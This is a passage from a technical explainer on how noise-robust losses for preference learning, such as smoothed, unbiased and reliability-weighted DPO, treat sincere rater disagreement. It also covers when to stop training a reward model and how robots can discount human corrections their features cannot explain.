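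The choice of estimator can therefore reverse the conclusion. The estimated share of a typical classifier's error that no model could remove ranged from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% is impossible, since the classifier would have to beat the best possible model. To avoid using the same votes twice, Inoshita also split each text's annotators into two groups, estimating the ceiling from one and scoring the classifier on the other. The only claim that all his checks supported was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error was irreducible, given the same texts, annotators and set of labels.

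## What do noise-robust losses assume, and what do they do to a misspecified model?

Noise-robust losses assume that every comparison has a correct label and that random errors reversed some of the training labels. They are designed to recover the scores that the correct labels would have produced. This can work well when the errors are random. But when labels conflict because people disagree, the same correction can make the model predict unanimity where raters split two to one.

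### The random-flip model

In the standard model, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adopt, a rater's true choice follows the Bradley-Terry model and chance then reverses the label with probability e. This flip rate is the same for every comparison and lies below one half. If a share p of true choices favour A, the share of labels that favour A is

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

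With a flip rate of 10%, a true preference of 90% shows up as 82%, and no observed preference can exceed 90%. This limit gives a quick check on any assumed flip rate. If 95% of a large number of raters choose the same response for some pair, the flip rate can't be more than about 5%.

There are two common corrections. Let L(w, l) be the usual cross-entropy loss when the label says that w beat l. Label smoothing mixes it with the loss for the opposite label:

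(1 − e)L(w, l) + eL(l, w).

Chowdhury and colleagues credit this version to a 2023 note by Mitchell, who called it conservative DPO.

Their own correction, robust DPO, starts from a requirement. They want a loss ℓ that equals the clean loss when averaged over possible flips. If w is the true winner, the learner sees the correct label with probability 1 − e and the reversed one with probability e, so

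(1 − e)ℓ(w, l) + eℓ(l, w) = L(w, l).

The same equation must hold with w and l swapped. Multiplying the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtracting, gives

ℓ(w, l) = [(1 − e)L(w, l) − eL(l, w)] / (1 − 2e).

Smoothing and the unbiased loss move the target in opposite directions, although their formulas look alike. If a share q of the labels favour A, the target preference under smoothing is (1 − e)q + e(1 − q), as if the labels had been randomly flipped a second time. Under the unbiased loss it is (q − e) / (1 − 2e), which undoes the flips. For example, if randomly flipping 10% of the labels has reduced the share favouring A from 90% to 82%, the target is 76% with smoothing and 90% with the unbiased loss.

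The two losses are easy to confuse in software. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the library's DPO trainer sets e for both with one argument, label_smoothing, and the "robust" loss type selects the unbiased loss. The *DPO Trainer* page requires e to be below 0.5 for that loss. At 0.5 the labels would carry no information and the formula would divide by zero.

### How hard each label pushes

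A third option is to keep maximum likelihood but account for label flips in the predicted probabilities. If the model gives the labelled winner probability p before flipping, and labels flip with probability e, the loss is −log((1 − e)p + e(1 − p)). With unlimited data and a correct model, minimizing this loss also recovers the true preferences.

The effect of a surprising label differs greatly between the three losses. The table shows how strongly a single label pushes the two scores apart under each loss when e is 10%. The formulas come from Chowdhury and colleagues and from *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025).

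| Probability the model gives to the label | 1% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Smoothing | 0.89 | 0.40 | −0.09 |
| Unbiased loss | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

Smoothing subtracts e from the cross-entropy push, so with e = 0.1 it starts to narrow the gap once the model gives the label a probability above 90%. The exact likelihood produces almost no push from a label that the model gives a very low probability. The unbiased loss adds e / (1 − 2e) to every push, including those from flipped labels. These additions point the right way on average only if correct labels outnumber flipped ones.

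That extra push never fades, which matters when each pair has only one label. The observed share is then 0 or 1, so the corrected target is below 0 or above 1. If the model can give each response any score, the unbiased loss falls without limit as the gap grows. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their proof by bounding the parameters and the model's outputs. Smoothing has a finite optimum on a single label, which is a gap of log 9 (about 2.2) when e is 10%.

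Undoing flips also requires more data. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound for a simplified language model implies that robust DPO needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as DPO would need with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

They tested the losses by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and the clean label always marked the review with the higher reward as better. They then flipped 40% of the labels. The table shows the average reward after training, where 1 is close to the maximum.

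| Method | Clean labels | Flipped, no correction | Flipped, smoothing | Flipped, unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Smoothing made DPO worse but helped the separate reward model, so the smoothed target alone doesn't determine how well smoothing works. The unbiased loss did best in both cases, on data that closely matched its assumptions, since all the disagreement came from labels being flipped at the same rate for every pair.

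### Flips can break a correct model

Random flips can make preferences impossible for a Bradley-Terry model to reproduce, even if the true preferences fit it. Suppose the true scores of A, B and C are 4, 2 and 0. The log-odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 4 for A over C, so the cycle sum is zero. Flipping 10% of the labels changes these log-odds to about 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05, and the cycle sum to 0.78. Flips shrink large gaps the most, because the observed log-odds can't exceed log 9. If the true gaps were much larger, the cycle sum would approach 2.2, which is more than the 2.08 of the three raters whose majority preferences form a cycle.

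The damage in this example is small. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit assigns scores of 2.43, 1.22 and 0 to A, B and C. The order is correct and the excess loss is 0.004.

Flipped labels don't change the model's ranking of the options if all pairs are equally common and each option has its own free score. The best fit then ranks options by average win rate, and flipping labels with probability e changes each average b to e + (1 − 2e)b, which keeps the averages in the same order.

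Flips can reverse the order when raters compare other pairs. Suppose the true scores are 6 for A, 5 for B, 2.5 for D and 0 for C, and raters compare only A with C, B with D and D with C. With 10% flips, the observed log-odds are 2.18 for A over C and 1.65 for each of the other two pairs. The fitted model puts A 2.18 above C and B 3.31 above C, so B wrongly ranks first. These comparisons form no loops, so the model fits the observed log-odds exactly and the excess loss is zero. Smoothing with e = 0.1 still ranks B first, while the unbiased loss with the same e recovers the true scores.

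### Learning the link function

The flipped preferences in these examples still depend only on the gap between two scores, but flipping changes the link function, the rule that turns a gap into a probability. The Bradley-Terry model fixes this rule as the logistic function σ, but after flipping it is e + (1 − 2e)σ(gap). A learner that could adjust the link could keep scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C and reproduce the flipped preferences exactly, without knowing e.

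Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, does this by alternating between fitting the scores and fitting the link. He first fits scores with a fixed link such as the logistic function. He then sorts the pairs by score gap and, wherever the win rate falls as the gap grows, averages the win rates on either side, which produces a link that never decreases. He refits the scores with the new link and repeats. The training error never rises, but the procedure may not find the best combination of scores and link. Yamasaki reports that the method can improve predictions and rankings on simulated data and on results from football, baseball and tennis.

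In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) trains language models directly without specifying the link. One of his methods predicts each comparison's probability from the actual win rate among comparisons with similar implicit score gaps. The scale of the rewards then can't be determined, because a different link can offset any change in scale. Kallus therefore fixes in advance how far the trained model may move from the reference model, which makes the best policy the same at any scale.

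Kallus compared the methods on simulated data, using 1,000 runs of 1,000 preference pairs each. The true link was an average of two logistic curves shifted by the same distance in opposite directions. With no shift, DPO's assumption was correct and all the methods did well. DPO's reward fell as the shift grew. The method based on actual win rates did best at every setting. The simulation kept a single true reward throughout, and Kallus's main guarantees also assume that the model class contains the ideal policy.

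A flexible link can't fit preferences that no ordering explains. In the earlier HodgeRank example, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and A beats C only 62% of the time. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, the gap between A and C is the largest of the three, so an increasing link can't give that pair the lowest probability.

For the three raters, a learned link lowers the loss but does not produce a useful ranking. The best fit with a non-decreasing link gives A, C and B scores of 1, 0 and −1. The link maps a score gap of 1 to a probability of one half and a gap of 2 to two thirds. This matches the preference for A over B exactly and treats the other two pairs as ties, cutting the excess loss from 0.0566 to 0.0378. But the order A-C-B contradicts two of the three majority preferences, and rotating the options gives two other orders with the same loss.

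### When the disagreement is not error

Correcting for flips can greatly exaggerate a real cycle. In the three-rater example, each majority preference has a probability of 2/3. A developer who treats the dissenting third of labels as mistakes would set e to 1/3. Under the unbiased loss, the target probability is then (2/3 − 1/3) / (1/3) = 1 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so the learner has to fit scores to a cycle on which everyone agrees.

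| Loss, with e = 1/3 for both corrections | Preference it aims at | Cycle sum | Excess loss of the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2/3 | 2.08 | 0.0566 |
| Smoothing | 5/9 | 0.67 | 0.0062 |
| Unbiased loss | 1 | Infinite | 0.6931 |

If the pairs are equally common, the best fit in every row gives all three options the same score, and only the target changes. Measured against each row's target, smoothing makes the misfit look about nine times smaller and the unbiased loss makes it look twelve times larger. So a developer can't compare the residual error of these losses without first deciding which labels count as mistakes.

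When the pairs are not equally common, the correction changes the scores too. In the earlier case where only 10% of comparisons are C against A, a model trained with ordinary cross-entropy predicts that C beats A 32% of the time. The unbiased loss with e = 1/3 lowers this to 6%. With the exact likelihood, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen, so the prediction approaches zero.

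Correcting for flips treats a lasting minority view as error even when there is no cycle. In the earlier example of a chatbot for college applicants, 55% of users slightly prefer an answer without information about a grant, and 45% need the information. Cross-entropy gives the answer without it a lead of 0.2. With e = 0.3, the unbiased loss raises the lead to 0.51. With e = 0.45, its optimum is a preference of 100%, which treats every rating from the users who need the information as a labelling error.

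Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner knows the flip rate e, and in practice they tune it by cross-validation. The labels for a single pair can't determine e. A 70 to 30 split could come from a true preference of 70% and no flips, or from unanimous raters and 30% flips.

### Flip rates that depend on the comparison

A uniform flip rate is unrealistic, since raters are more likely to make mistakes when two long answers are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues therefore propose FA-DPO, which estimates a separate flip rate for each comparison. It uses the exact likelihood and predicts the flip rate from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their implicit rewards. It trains the flip-rate model first, using what the language model has learned early in training, and then updates the two models in turn.

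When the estimated flip rate is 50%, FA-DPO ignores the label. Above 50%, it trains the model towards the opposite of the labelled preference. Xu and colleagues justify this by assuming that raters share a general human intention that follows the Bradley-Terry model, and that outside causes such as distraction or tampering then corrupt the labels.

If the flip rate for each pair can take any value, this approach can attribute any misfit to label noise. Suppose the learner assigns probability 1 to A-B-C being the correct order. Flip rates of 1/3 for A against B, 1/3 for B against C and 2/3 for C against A then reproduce the three raters' pooled preferences exactly. The flip rates account for the cycle, so no residual error remains. The order B-C-A fits equally well if the flip rate is 2/3 for A against B and 1/3 for the other two pairs. FA-DPO's flip model is much more restricted than this,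 but it could still treat disagreement as corruption. For example, if people disagree most about long answers, it may learn that labels on long answers are unreliable.

### Weighting individual labels

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, remove the inputs from the flip model and give each label its own reliability weight w between 0 and 1. If the model being trained gives the labelled winner a probability of p, the probability of the label becomes wp + (1 − w)(1 − p). A weight of 1 keeps the label as given, a weight of one half removes its influence, and a weight of 0 reverses it.

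With so many free weights, almost any scores could fit, so the method, RW-DPO, penalises weights that differ from 1. It begins with an ordinary DPO fit. Labels that match this fit, or conflict with it only mildly, keep a weight of 1. The method lowers the weights of labels that conflict more strongly, then trains the model again with the new weights. The penalty stops growing once a weight is low enough, so if a label keeps conflicting with the model, its weight can fall to 0, and the label then counts as a preference for the other response.

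A label can contradict the model without being wrong. Suppose two thirds of raters truly prefer A, and 10% of labels are flipped at random. Sincere labels for B then make up 30% of all labels, and flipped ones make up 6.7%. Only 18% of the labels for B are errors, so reversing them all would be wrong for the other 82%. If 99% of raters truly preferred A, with the same flip rate, 92% of the labels for B would be errors.

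Luo and colleagues prove a limit of this kind. Suppose the learner knows the true score gap d for a pair, and the label is equally likely to be correct or reversed. No method can then decide which it is with an error rate below

1 / (1 + exp(|d|)).

When raters prefer one response two to one, a third of them sincerely prefer the other response, and when the gap is 3, about 5% do. Finding every flipped label in a large dataset requires gaps on the scale of log n for n comparisons. For 10,000 comparisons, log n is 9.2, and at a gap of that size only about one rater in 10,000 sincerely prefers the other response.

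RW-DPO also provably finds the right direction for the scores even when a fixed share of labels is flipped. The proof covers a linear model in which the true gaps grow faster than log n as data accumulates. Sincere disagreement therefore almost disappears in the limit, whereas the designers in TASTE split three to two on nearly half the pairs.

When raters really disagree, the starting fit affects which labels lose weight. In the unequal version of the three-rater example, the labels for C over A conflict most strongly with the first fit. They would lose weight first, even though two thirds of the raters who judged that pair chose C. Retraining with less weight on those labels would widen the gap in favour of A.

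Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate both the correct labels and the annotators' reliability. Their method, RGPO, then prioritizes comparisons on which annotators largely agree. They report that it outperforms widely used alternatives on alignment benchmarks. Knowing who gave each label can help identify careless annotators. But if the main evidence of unreliability is disagreement with others, an annotator who consistently holds a minority preference will look careless too. Prioritizing consensus also gives less weight to the comparisons where a single score is most likely to fail.

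### What the benchmarks test

Most tests of these methods flip labels at random in an existing dataset and check whether performance drops. Luo and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of the labels used to train a language model. RW-DPO's win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose, and the method matched the strongest recent alternative. It also beat ordinary DPO trained on the labels before any flips. Undoing the added flips can't explain that last result. The method may have corrected mistakes already in the data, or gained from favouring the majority more strongly.

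Results without added flips show the same ambiguity. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on about 27,000 safety comparisons with their original labels. After 30% of training, their method starts to partly reverse the loss on a few comparisons that the model strongly contradicts. It also limits the influence of comparisons with unusually high losses. The table gives win rates in percent, judged by GPT-4.1 mini. Dr. DPO is another robust variant, designed to hedge against worst-case noise.

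| Method | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 73.7 | 69.2 | 75.8 |
| Smoothing | 45.3 | 72.9 | 59.5 | 67.7 |
| Unbiased loss | 46.5 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 83.8 | 82.5 | 88.9 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 85.5 | 84.0 | 90.2 |

The unbiased loss beat DPO on all four models, while smoothing did worse than DPO on three. For Llama-3-8B, harmful prompts succeeded 27% of the time after DPO, 38% after smoothing and 7% after the unbiased loss, as scored by one automated safety judge. The dataset could contain many mistaken labels, or every label could be correct and DPO could have moved the model too little. The tests can't separate these explanations, because the unbiased loss moves the model more than DPO does on every comparison, and smoothing moves it less.

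Liu and colleagues also report that CompassDPO performs especially well when they deliberately flip labels. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that raising the flip rate by 10% can reduce alignment performance by 30%, so resistance to random errors is useful. But this resistance is little evidence that a method can handle disagreement that varies with the rater or the prompt, because random flips don't depend on either.

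A perfect result on random flips can't show that a method preserves minority views. Suppose all raters choose with certainty, and 20% of them hold the opposite preference to the rest on every pair. If each pair gets one anonymous label from a randomly drawn rater, the data look exactly like unanimous preferences with 20% random flips. A method that recovers the "clean" labels in the second case must also remove the minority's preferences in the first. On the benchmark, removing the dissenting labels counts as success because the designers know they added those labels themselves.

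## When should training stop if zero error is not available?

Some learning methods stop automatically once they make no mistakes on the training data. When raters contradict one another, training may never reach that point, so the developer has to choose a different stopping point.

### The perceptron and the pocket algorithm

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, changes its weights only after a mistake. For comparisons with one score per option, it adds 1 to the winner's score and subtracts 1 from the loser's whenever the winner's score is not above the loser's.

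Suppose the labels say that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, and all three scores start at 0. The first comparison is a tie, so the scores of A, B and C become 1, −1 and 0. B is now below C, so the second comparison changes them to 1, 0 and −1. These scores agree with all three labels, so the perceptron makes no more changes.

If the last label is "C beats A" instead, the first two corrections are the same, but the third subtracts 1 from A's score and adds 1 to C's, which returns every score to 0. Every later pass repeats the same three corrections.

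In 1962 Albert Novikoff proved a limit on how many corrections the perceptron makes when some set of weights fits all the labels. Suppose weights of length 1 put every winner above its loser by at least γ > 0, and the difference in features between the two options has length at most R. Each correction moves the perceptron's weights at least γ further in the direction of these ideal weights, so after k corrections the perceptron's weights have length at least kγ. Because each correction follows a mistake, it adds at most R² to the squared length, so the length is also at most R√k. Both bounds can hold only if k ≤ (R/γ)². In the consistent example the limit is 4, and the perceptron needs 2 corrections. If no weights fit all the labels, no such γ exists and the proof gives no limit.

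Stephen Gallant's pocket algorithm (1990) deals with this by keeping a copy of the best weights found so far while the perceptron continues training. The simplest version ranks weights by how many randomly drawn examples they classify correctly in a row. Another version also checks the whole training set, and replaces the copy only if the new weights classify more examples correctly. In the cycle, scores of 1, 0 and −1 agree with two of the three labels, the most any scores can match.

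The pocket algorithm keeps the best weights found so far, but it doesn't determine when to stop training. When a model gives each option a single score, the best it can do is produce a ranking that contradicts the fewest ratings. Finding such a ranking is the NP-hard problem described earlier, so there is no known fast way to check in general whether the saved weights already produce one.

### Contradictions keep the scores finite

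Contradictory labels stop the perceptron from settling, but they can help cross-entropy training settle on finite scores. When the labels are consistent, such as one label each for A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, widening the gaps between the scores always lowers the loss, so no finite scores minimize it.

Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the maximum-likelihood scores of the Bradley-Terry model are finite, and unique apart from a constant added to all of them, if and only if a chain of wins leads from every option to every other. In the consistent example, no chain leads to A because nothing has beaten it. Adding one label for C over A completes the chain, since A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The maximum-likelihood scores are then 0.84 for A, 0.42 for B and 0 for C.

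If the labels are consistent, training can stop once the loss summed over all comparisons falls below log 2 (0.693). Any comparison whose winner does not score above its loser has a loss of at least log 2, so a total below that means the scores agree with every label. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) proves a more general version that also covers rankings and demonstrations. Contradictory labels can never bring the total below log 2, because any set of scores gets at least one of them wrong. The three labels of a cycle have a total loss of at least 3 log 2, or 2.08.

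Reward-model data often fail Ford's condition, because each response typically appears in only one comparison. If each response's score could be adjusted independently, training would widen the gap between every winner and its loser without limit. A neural network's scores can't be adjusted independently because they all depend on the same parameters. But if the network is large enough to score every winner above its loser, multiplying all its scores by an ever larger number still moves the training loss towards zero.

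### Training loss below the noise floor

A training loss well below the noise floor is a sign that the model has memorised labels. Suppose raters split three to one on every comparison, each comparison has one label, and the model correctly gives the majority's choice a probability of 75%. Its expected loss is 0.562, the noise floor. Further training then shifts each score gap towards the labelled response.

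| Gap added for the labelled winner | Training loss | Loss on new labels for the same comparisons | Accuracy on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 62.5% |

The first addition halves the training loss but makes the predictions worse. Accuracy doesn't change at that point, because the majority's choice still has the higher score in every comparison. With an addition of 2, the model fits every training label, including the quarter that went against the majority, and its accuracy on new labels falls.

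A training loss slightly below the floor is normal. With 10,000 comparisons like these, chance moves the average loss of a perfect model by about 0.005 either way. Fitting k parameters to n comparisons by maximum likelihood lowers the training loss by roughly another k/(2n), which is 0.005 for 100 parameters. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a training loss of 0.50.

A model can memorise labels even while its training loss is above the floor. A model that is too narrow starts from a higher loss, so it can memorise many labels before its loss falls below the floor. The floor is also an estimate, and small panels of raters tend to make it too low, as the three-vote example showed.

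### What happens after one epoch

An epoch is one pass through the training data. During the first epoch, the model predicts each comparison's label before training on it, so the training loss also estimates the loss on new comparisons. From the second epoch onwards, the model has already trained on every label, so the training loss can fall below the loss on new comparisons.

Several teams have found that reward models get worse after about one epoch of training. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that the loss on test data can rise after the first epoch, and Cohere's 2025 technical report on its Command A language model describes a collapse in the second.

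In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on PRISM, the dataset of 100-point scores described earlier, and on Community Alignment, in which people pick the best of four responses. They started from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and trained only a small set of added parameters. Validation loss and accuracy were best after a single epoch.

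| Dataset | Accuracy after one epoch | Accuracy after three epochs |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 65% | 63% |
| Community Alignment | 72% | 69% |

Meanwhile the training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, and kept doing so in a few runs that continued for ten epochs. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised all the data. The training loss for PRISM included extra terms, one of which depended on how strongly the rater preferred the chosen response, so we can't compare its value directly with a noise floor.

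The team trained 25 models per dataset on different groups of raters to find out which pairs the models memorised. For each pair, 20 models trained on it and five did not. Memorisation is the average probability that the 20 models gave to the rater's actual choice, minus the average probability that the other five gave to it.

The models memorised easy pairs most, meaning those where one response was strongly preferred. In PRISM, the further apart a rater's two scores were, the better the models did on that pair after training on it. Their performance on held-out pairs barely depended on this difference, except when it was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that when a model already gets a pair right, widening its gap between the two responses is a safe way to lower the loss. The PRISM loss also has an extra term that treats strongly preferred responses differently, which could produce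 the same pattern. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term and the team estimated the strength of preference from other people's choices.

Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation and say that an ideal reward model would memorise difficult, controversial pairs instead. Whether memorising helps depends on why a pair is difficult. If the raters split evenly, a single label is almost no help in predicting the next rater's choice, and memorising it makes the prediction worse. Memorising helps more with unusual cases on which raters agree.

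The models learned crude rules, generally predicting that people would prefer longer responses and ones that complied with the request. Some of what they memorised was exceptions to these rules, where a rater preferred a short answer or a refusal. Stopping early would prevent some of this memorising, but it would not remove the rules, which the models also applied to new pairs.

A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with slightly more memorising. Verhoeven and colleagues cite earlier work that found training only a few added parameters leads to less memorising than training the whole network. A developer who trains all the parameters might therefore see a larger fall in accuracy after the first epoch.

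### One rare comparison

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace the problem to comparisons that appear only once or a few times. In their example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. All choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the first option has a 73% chance of winning each comparison.

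The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the gap between the first two options. The single comparison gives an infinite gap whichever option wins, because Ford's condition fails for the third option. The third option wins with probability 27%. If it does, its score rises without limit, and a system that optimises this reward will choose it, although its true reward is 0.

Stopping after one step of gradient descent avoids this mistake. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, this step makes each option's score proportional to its wins minus its losses, so one unlucky label can move a score only slightly. Suppose the first option beats the second 731 times out of 1,000 and loses its only comparison with the third. The three options' net wins are 461, −462 and 1, so the first still ranks highest.

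However, an option's net wins depend on how often people compare it as well as on how good it is. An option that wins 60 of 100 comparisons has 20 net wins, while one that wins 9 of 10 has 8. In the three-option example, the second and third options are equally good, but a single step puts the second far below the third. If all pairs are equally common, this distortion disappears and a single step produces the Borda order, as full training would.

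Zhu and colleagues offer the result to explain why training for one or two epochs works. The connection is loose, because the proof covers a table with a separate score for each option, while an epoch of neural network training contains many steps that each change the scores of many responses at once.

### Iterative data smoothing

Their own method, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. Each label starts at 1 for the winner. After every epoch, the method replaces it with a mixture of the old label and the model's current prediction:

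new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × predicted probability.

With β = 0.7, the value used in the neural network experiments, a label of 1 and a prediction of 60% give a new label of 0.72. Widening the gap beyond 0.94, the log-odds of 0.72, then no longer reduces the loss.

The method relies on scores changing faster than labels, which happens when a pair appears often. The model's prediction for such a pair can reach the observed win rate before the labels have changed much. If a pair appears only once, its scores hardly move, so the model keeps predicting about one half and the label drifts towards that. The model therefore learns little from rare comparisons.

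Zhu and colleagues prove that if this process ran forever, every option would end up with the same score. By this analysis, the method also has to stop after the common pairs have settled and before their labels drift towards 50%. But the proof makes an assumption that does not match their written algorithm. Suppose the model gives A a 73% chance of beating B. In the proof, the labels on comparisons that B won move towards a 73% preference for B. In the written algorithm, all the labels for the pair move towards a 73% preference for A, so their average can stay at 73% indefinitely.

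In the written version, the scores do not necessarily decay. If each option has a free score that starts at zero and the steps are very small, this version is equivalent to gradient descent on the ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squares of the scores. Whenever the scores change, the labels move proportionally towards the model's predictions, which reduces the gradient exactly as the penalty would.

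In the three-option example, we can add a penalty of five times the sum of the squared scores to the total loss. If the first option wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second and loses to the third, the scores settle at 0.46, −0.52 and 0.06. The first option still ranks highest, and its lead over the second is 0.97, close to the true value of 1. We now have to choose the size of the penalty, which depends on the two step sizes, instead of the stopping time.

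Zhu and colleagues also tested the method on neural networks with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while with smoothing the test loss kept falling until it levelled off. The method still needed held-out data, because the team used a validation set to choose the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to restore at the end of each epoch. The labels came from a larger reward model, with random variation that followed the Bradley-Terry formula, so the test included no preference cycles or lasting differences between raters.

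### Comparing the stopping rules

| Rule | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after one epoch | Nothing beyond the training data | One pass may be too little or too much |
| Lowest held-out loss | Comparisons kept out of training | Overlap with the training data hides memorising |
| Highest held-out accuracy | Comparisons kept out of training | It ignores overconfidence |
| Plateau in training loss | A threshold for "no longer improving" | The loss can level off for several reasons, or keep falling through memorising |
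| Training loss reaches the noise floor | An estimate of the floor | The estimate may be wrong, or the model may be unable to reach the floor |

Stopping after one epoch takes little compute and has the most direct support from experiments on reward models. But how often the model sees each response in an epoch depends on the dataset. The first turn of a PRISM conversation shows up to four responses, which form six pairs, so the model may see each response three times in one epoch. On a small dataset without this repetition, the model may need more than one epoch to learn even the common patterns.

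Stopping based on held-out loss adapts the length of training to the data and the learning rate. Held-out loss also rises when the model becomes overconfident. In the table of memorised labels, the loss on new labels rose before accuracy changed. The held-out comparisons should use different prompts from the training data, and different raters if the model has to work for people it has not seen. Verhoeven and colleagues split their data by rater so that a model could not benefit from learning one person's tastes.

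Held-out accuracy is easier to interpret, but it depends only on the order of the scores. In the three-rater example, scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 for A, B and C have an accuracy of 5/9, and so do scores of 6, 3 and 0. The expected loss is 0.69 with the small gaps and 2.03 with the large ones, but a developer who watches only accuracy would have no reason to prefer the small gaps. Accuracy is also noisy. With 1,000 held-out comparisons, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Testing every checkpoint on the same comparisons cancels some of this noise.

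A plateau rule needs no held-out data. Brown and colleagues use one to learn rewards for simulated robots and games from preferences and demonstrations. They stop training the reward model when its training loss changes by less than 10% on three consecutive steps. They chose this rule because the amount of each kind of feedback changes during training, so a fixed number of epochs would be too many for some mixtures and too few for others.

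The evidence for this dynamic stopping rule is mixed. Brown and colleagues compared it with fixed numbers of epochs only for another method, AILP, and not for their own. It gave a higher final reward than training for one, two, four or eight epochs in three of eight tests, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. All the feedback was synthetic.

The threshold would also need adjusting for a large reward model. Training usually starts with a loss near 0.693, so a 10% change would require the loss to fall below 0.624 in a single step. With a small learning rate, the rule could stop training after three steps. A stricter threshold has a different problem, because a loss that seems to have levelled off during the first epoch can drop again as soon as the model trains on the same comparisons a second time.

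A noise-floor rule stops training when the model's error on the training labels falls to the share of those labels expected to be wrong. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, tested this rule for image classification. It would be ideal if a network learned every correct label before it memorised any incorrect one. In practice, networks start memorising incorrect labels before they have learned all the correct ones, and the rule generally did worse than stopping at the lowest error on a small validation set with correct labels.

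Song and colleagues found that networks memorised wrong labels sooner when the mislabelled images in each class all received the same wrong label than when the errors were spread at random. Preference data could contain similar regularities. If many raters mistakenly favour the longer of two answers, a network can learn this pattern well before it starts memorising individual labels, and stopping at the noise floor would not prevent it.

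A model that is too narrow may never reach the floor, so the rule may never stop training. For example, with thousands of labels on each of the three pairs in the cycle, a reward model's training loss levels off near 0.693, above the floor of 0.637. If each label belongs to a different prompt, a large network may reach 0.637, but only by memorising labels, so the rule would stop it too late. A noise-corrected loss needs its own floor, and the unbiased loss described earlier has none when each pair has a single label and the scores can take any value.

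For most reward models, the best of these rules is to stop according to held-out loss. A single epoch is a reasonable default when there are too few comparisons to hold any out. Preference data rarely include the correct labels that Song and colleagues used for validation, since there may be no correct answer when people sincerely disagree. The held-out comparisons therefore contain the same kinds of contradictions as the training data, but they can still show when overfitting begins, because memorising the training labels does not help the model predict new ones.

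But the lowest held-out loss does not show whether the model class is adequate. In the earlier drug-dose example, the model's held-out loss would fall to about 0.649 and then stop improving. If raters split 65 to 35, a model that predicted that split exactly would reach almost the same loss. The two loss curves could have the same shape and reach their lowest point after the same number of steps, even though almost 70% of the first model's loss is avoidable and none of the second's is.

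## What can a learner do when the residual is large?

A developer who finds a large residual can give less weight to ratings the model cannot fit, use a more expressive model, or change how people rate. Each option has a drawback, and which one helps depends on whether the error comes from careless raters or a model that is too limited.

### Learning less from input the model cannot explain

Some of the clearest tests of the first option come from robotics. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm carries a cup while a person pushes the arm to correct its path. The robot scores paths on a few features, such as the cup's distance from the table. If the person wants the cup further from their body and the robot has no feature for that, an ordinary learner still fits the push to the features it has, and may infer that the person wants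 the cup closer to the table.

The team extended the method to full demonstrations in Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Both papers assume that the probability of an action u is

P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × C_θ(u)),

where θ holds the weights on the features and C_θ(u) is the cost of the action under those weights. The number β measures how closely the person seems to follow that cost. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person almost always picks the cheapest one.

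Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it along with θ. If the person's action looks inefficient under every θ, the best estimate of β is close to zero. At β = 0 all values of θ predict the same behaviour, so the action leaves the robot's beliefs about θ unchanged.

For pushes, the robot needs an answer almost immediately, so the team uses a shortcut. The robot calculates the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, then estimates

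β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ sets how much the person dislikes effort. Take k = 7 and λ = 1. If a person pushes with strength 5 and the smallest sufficient push was 4.9, β is about 3.5. If a push of strength 1 would have been enough, β is about 0.15, and the person was probably trying to change something else.

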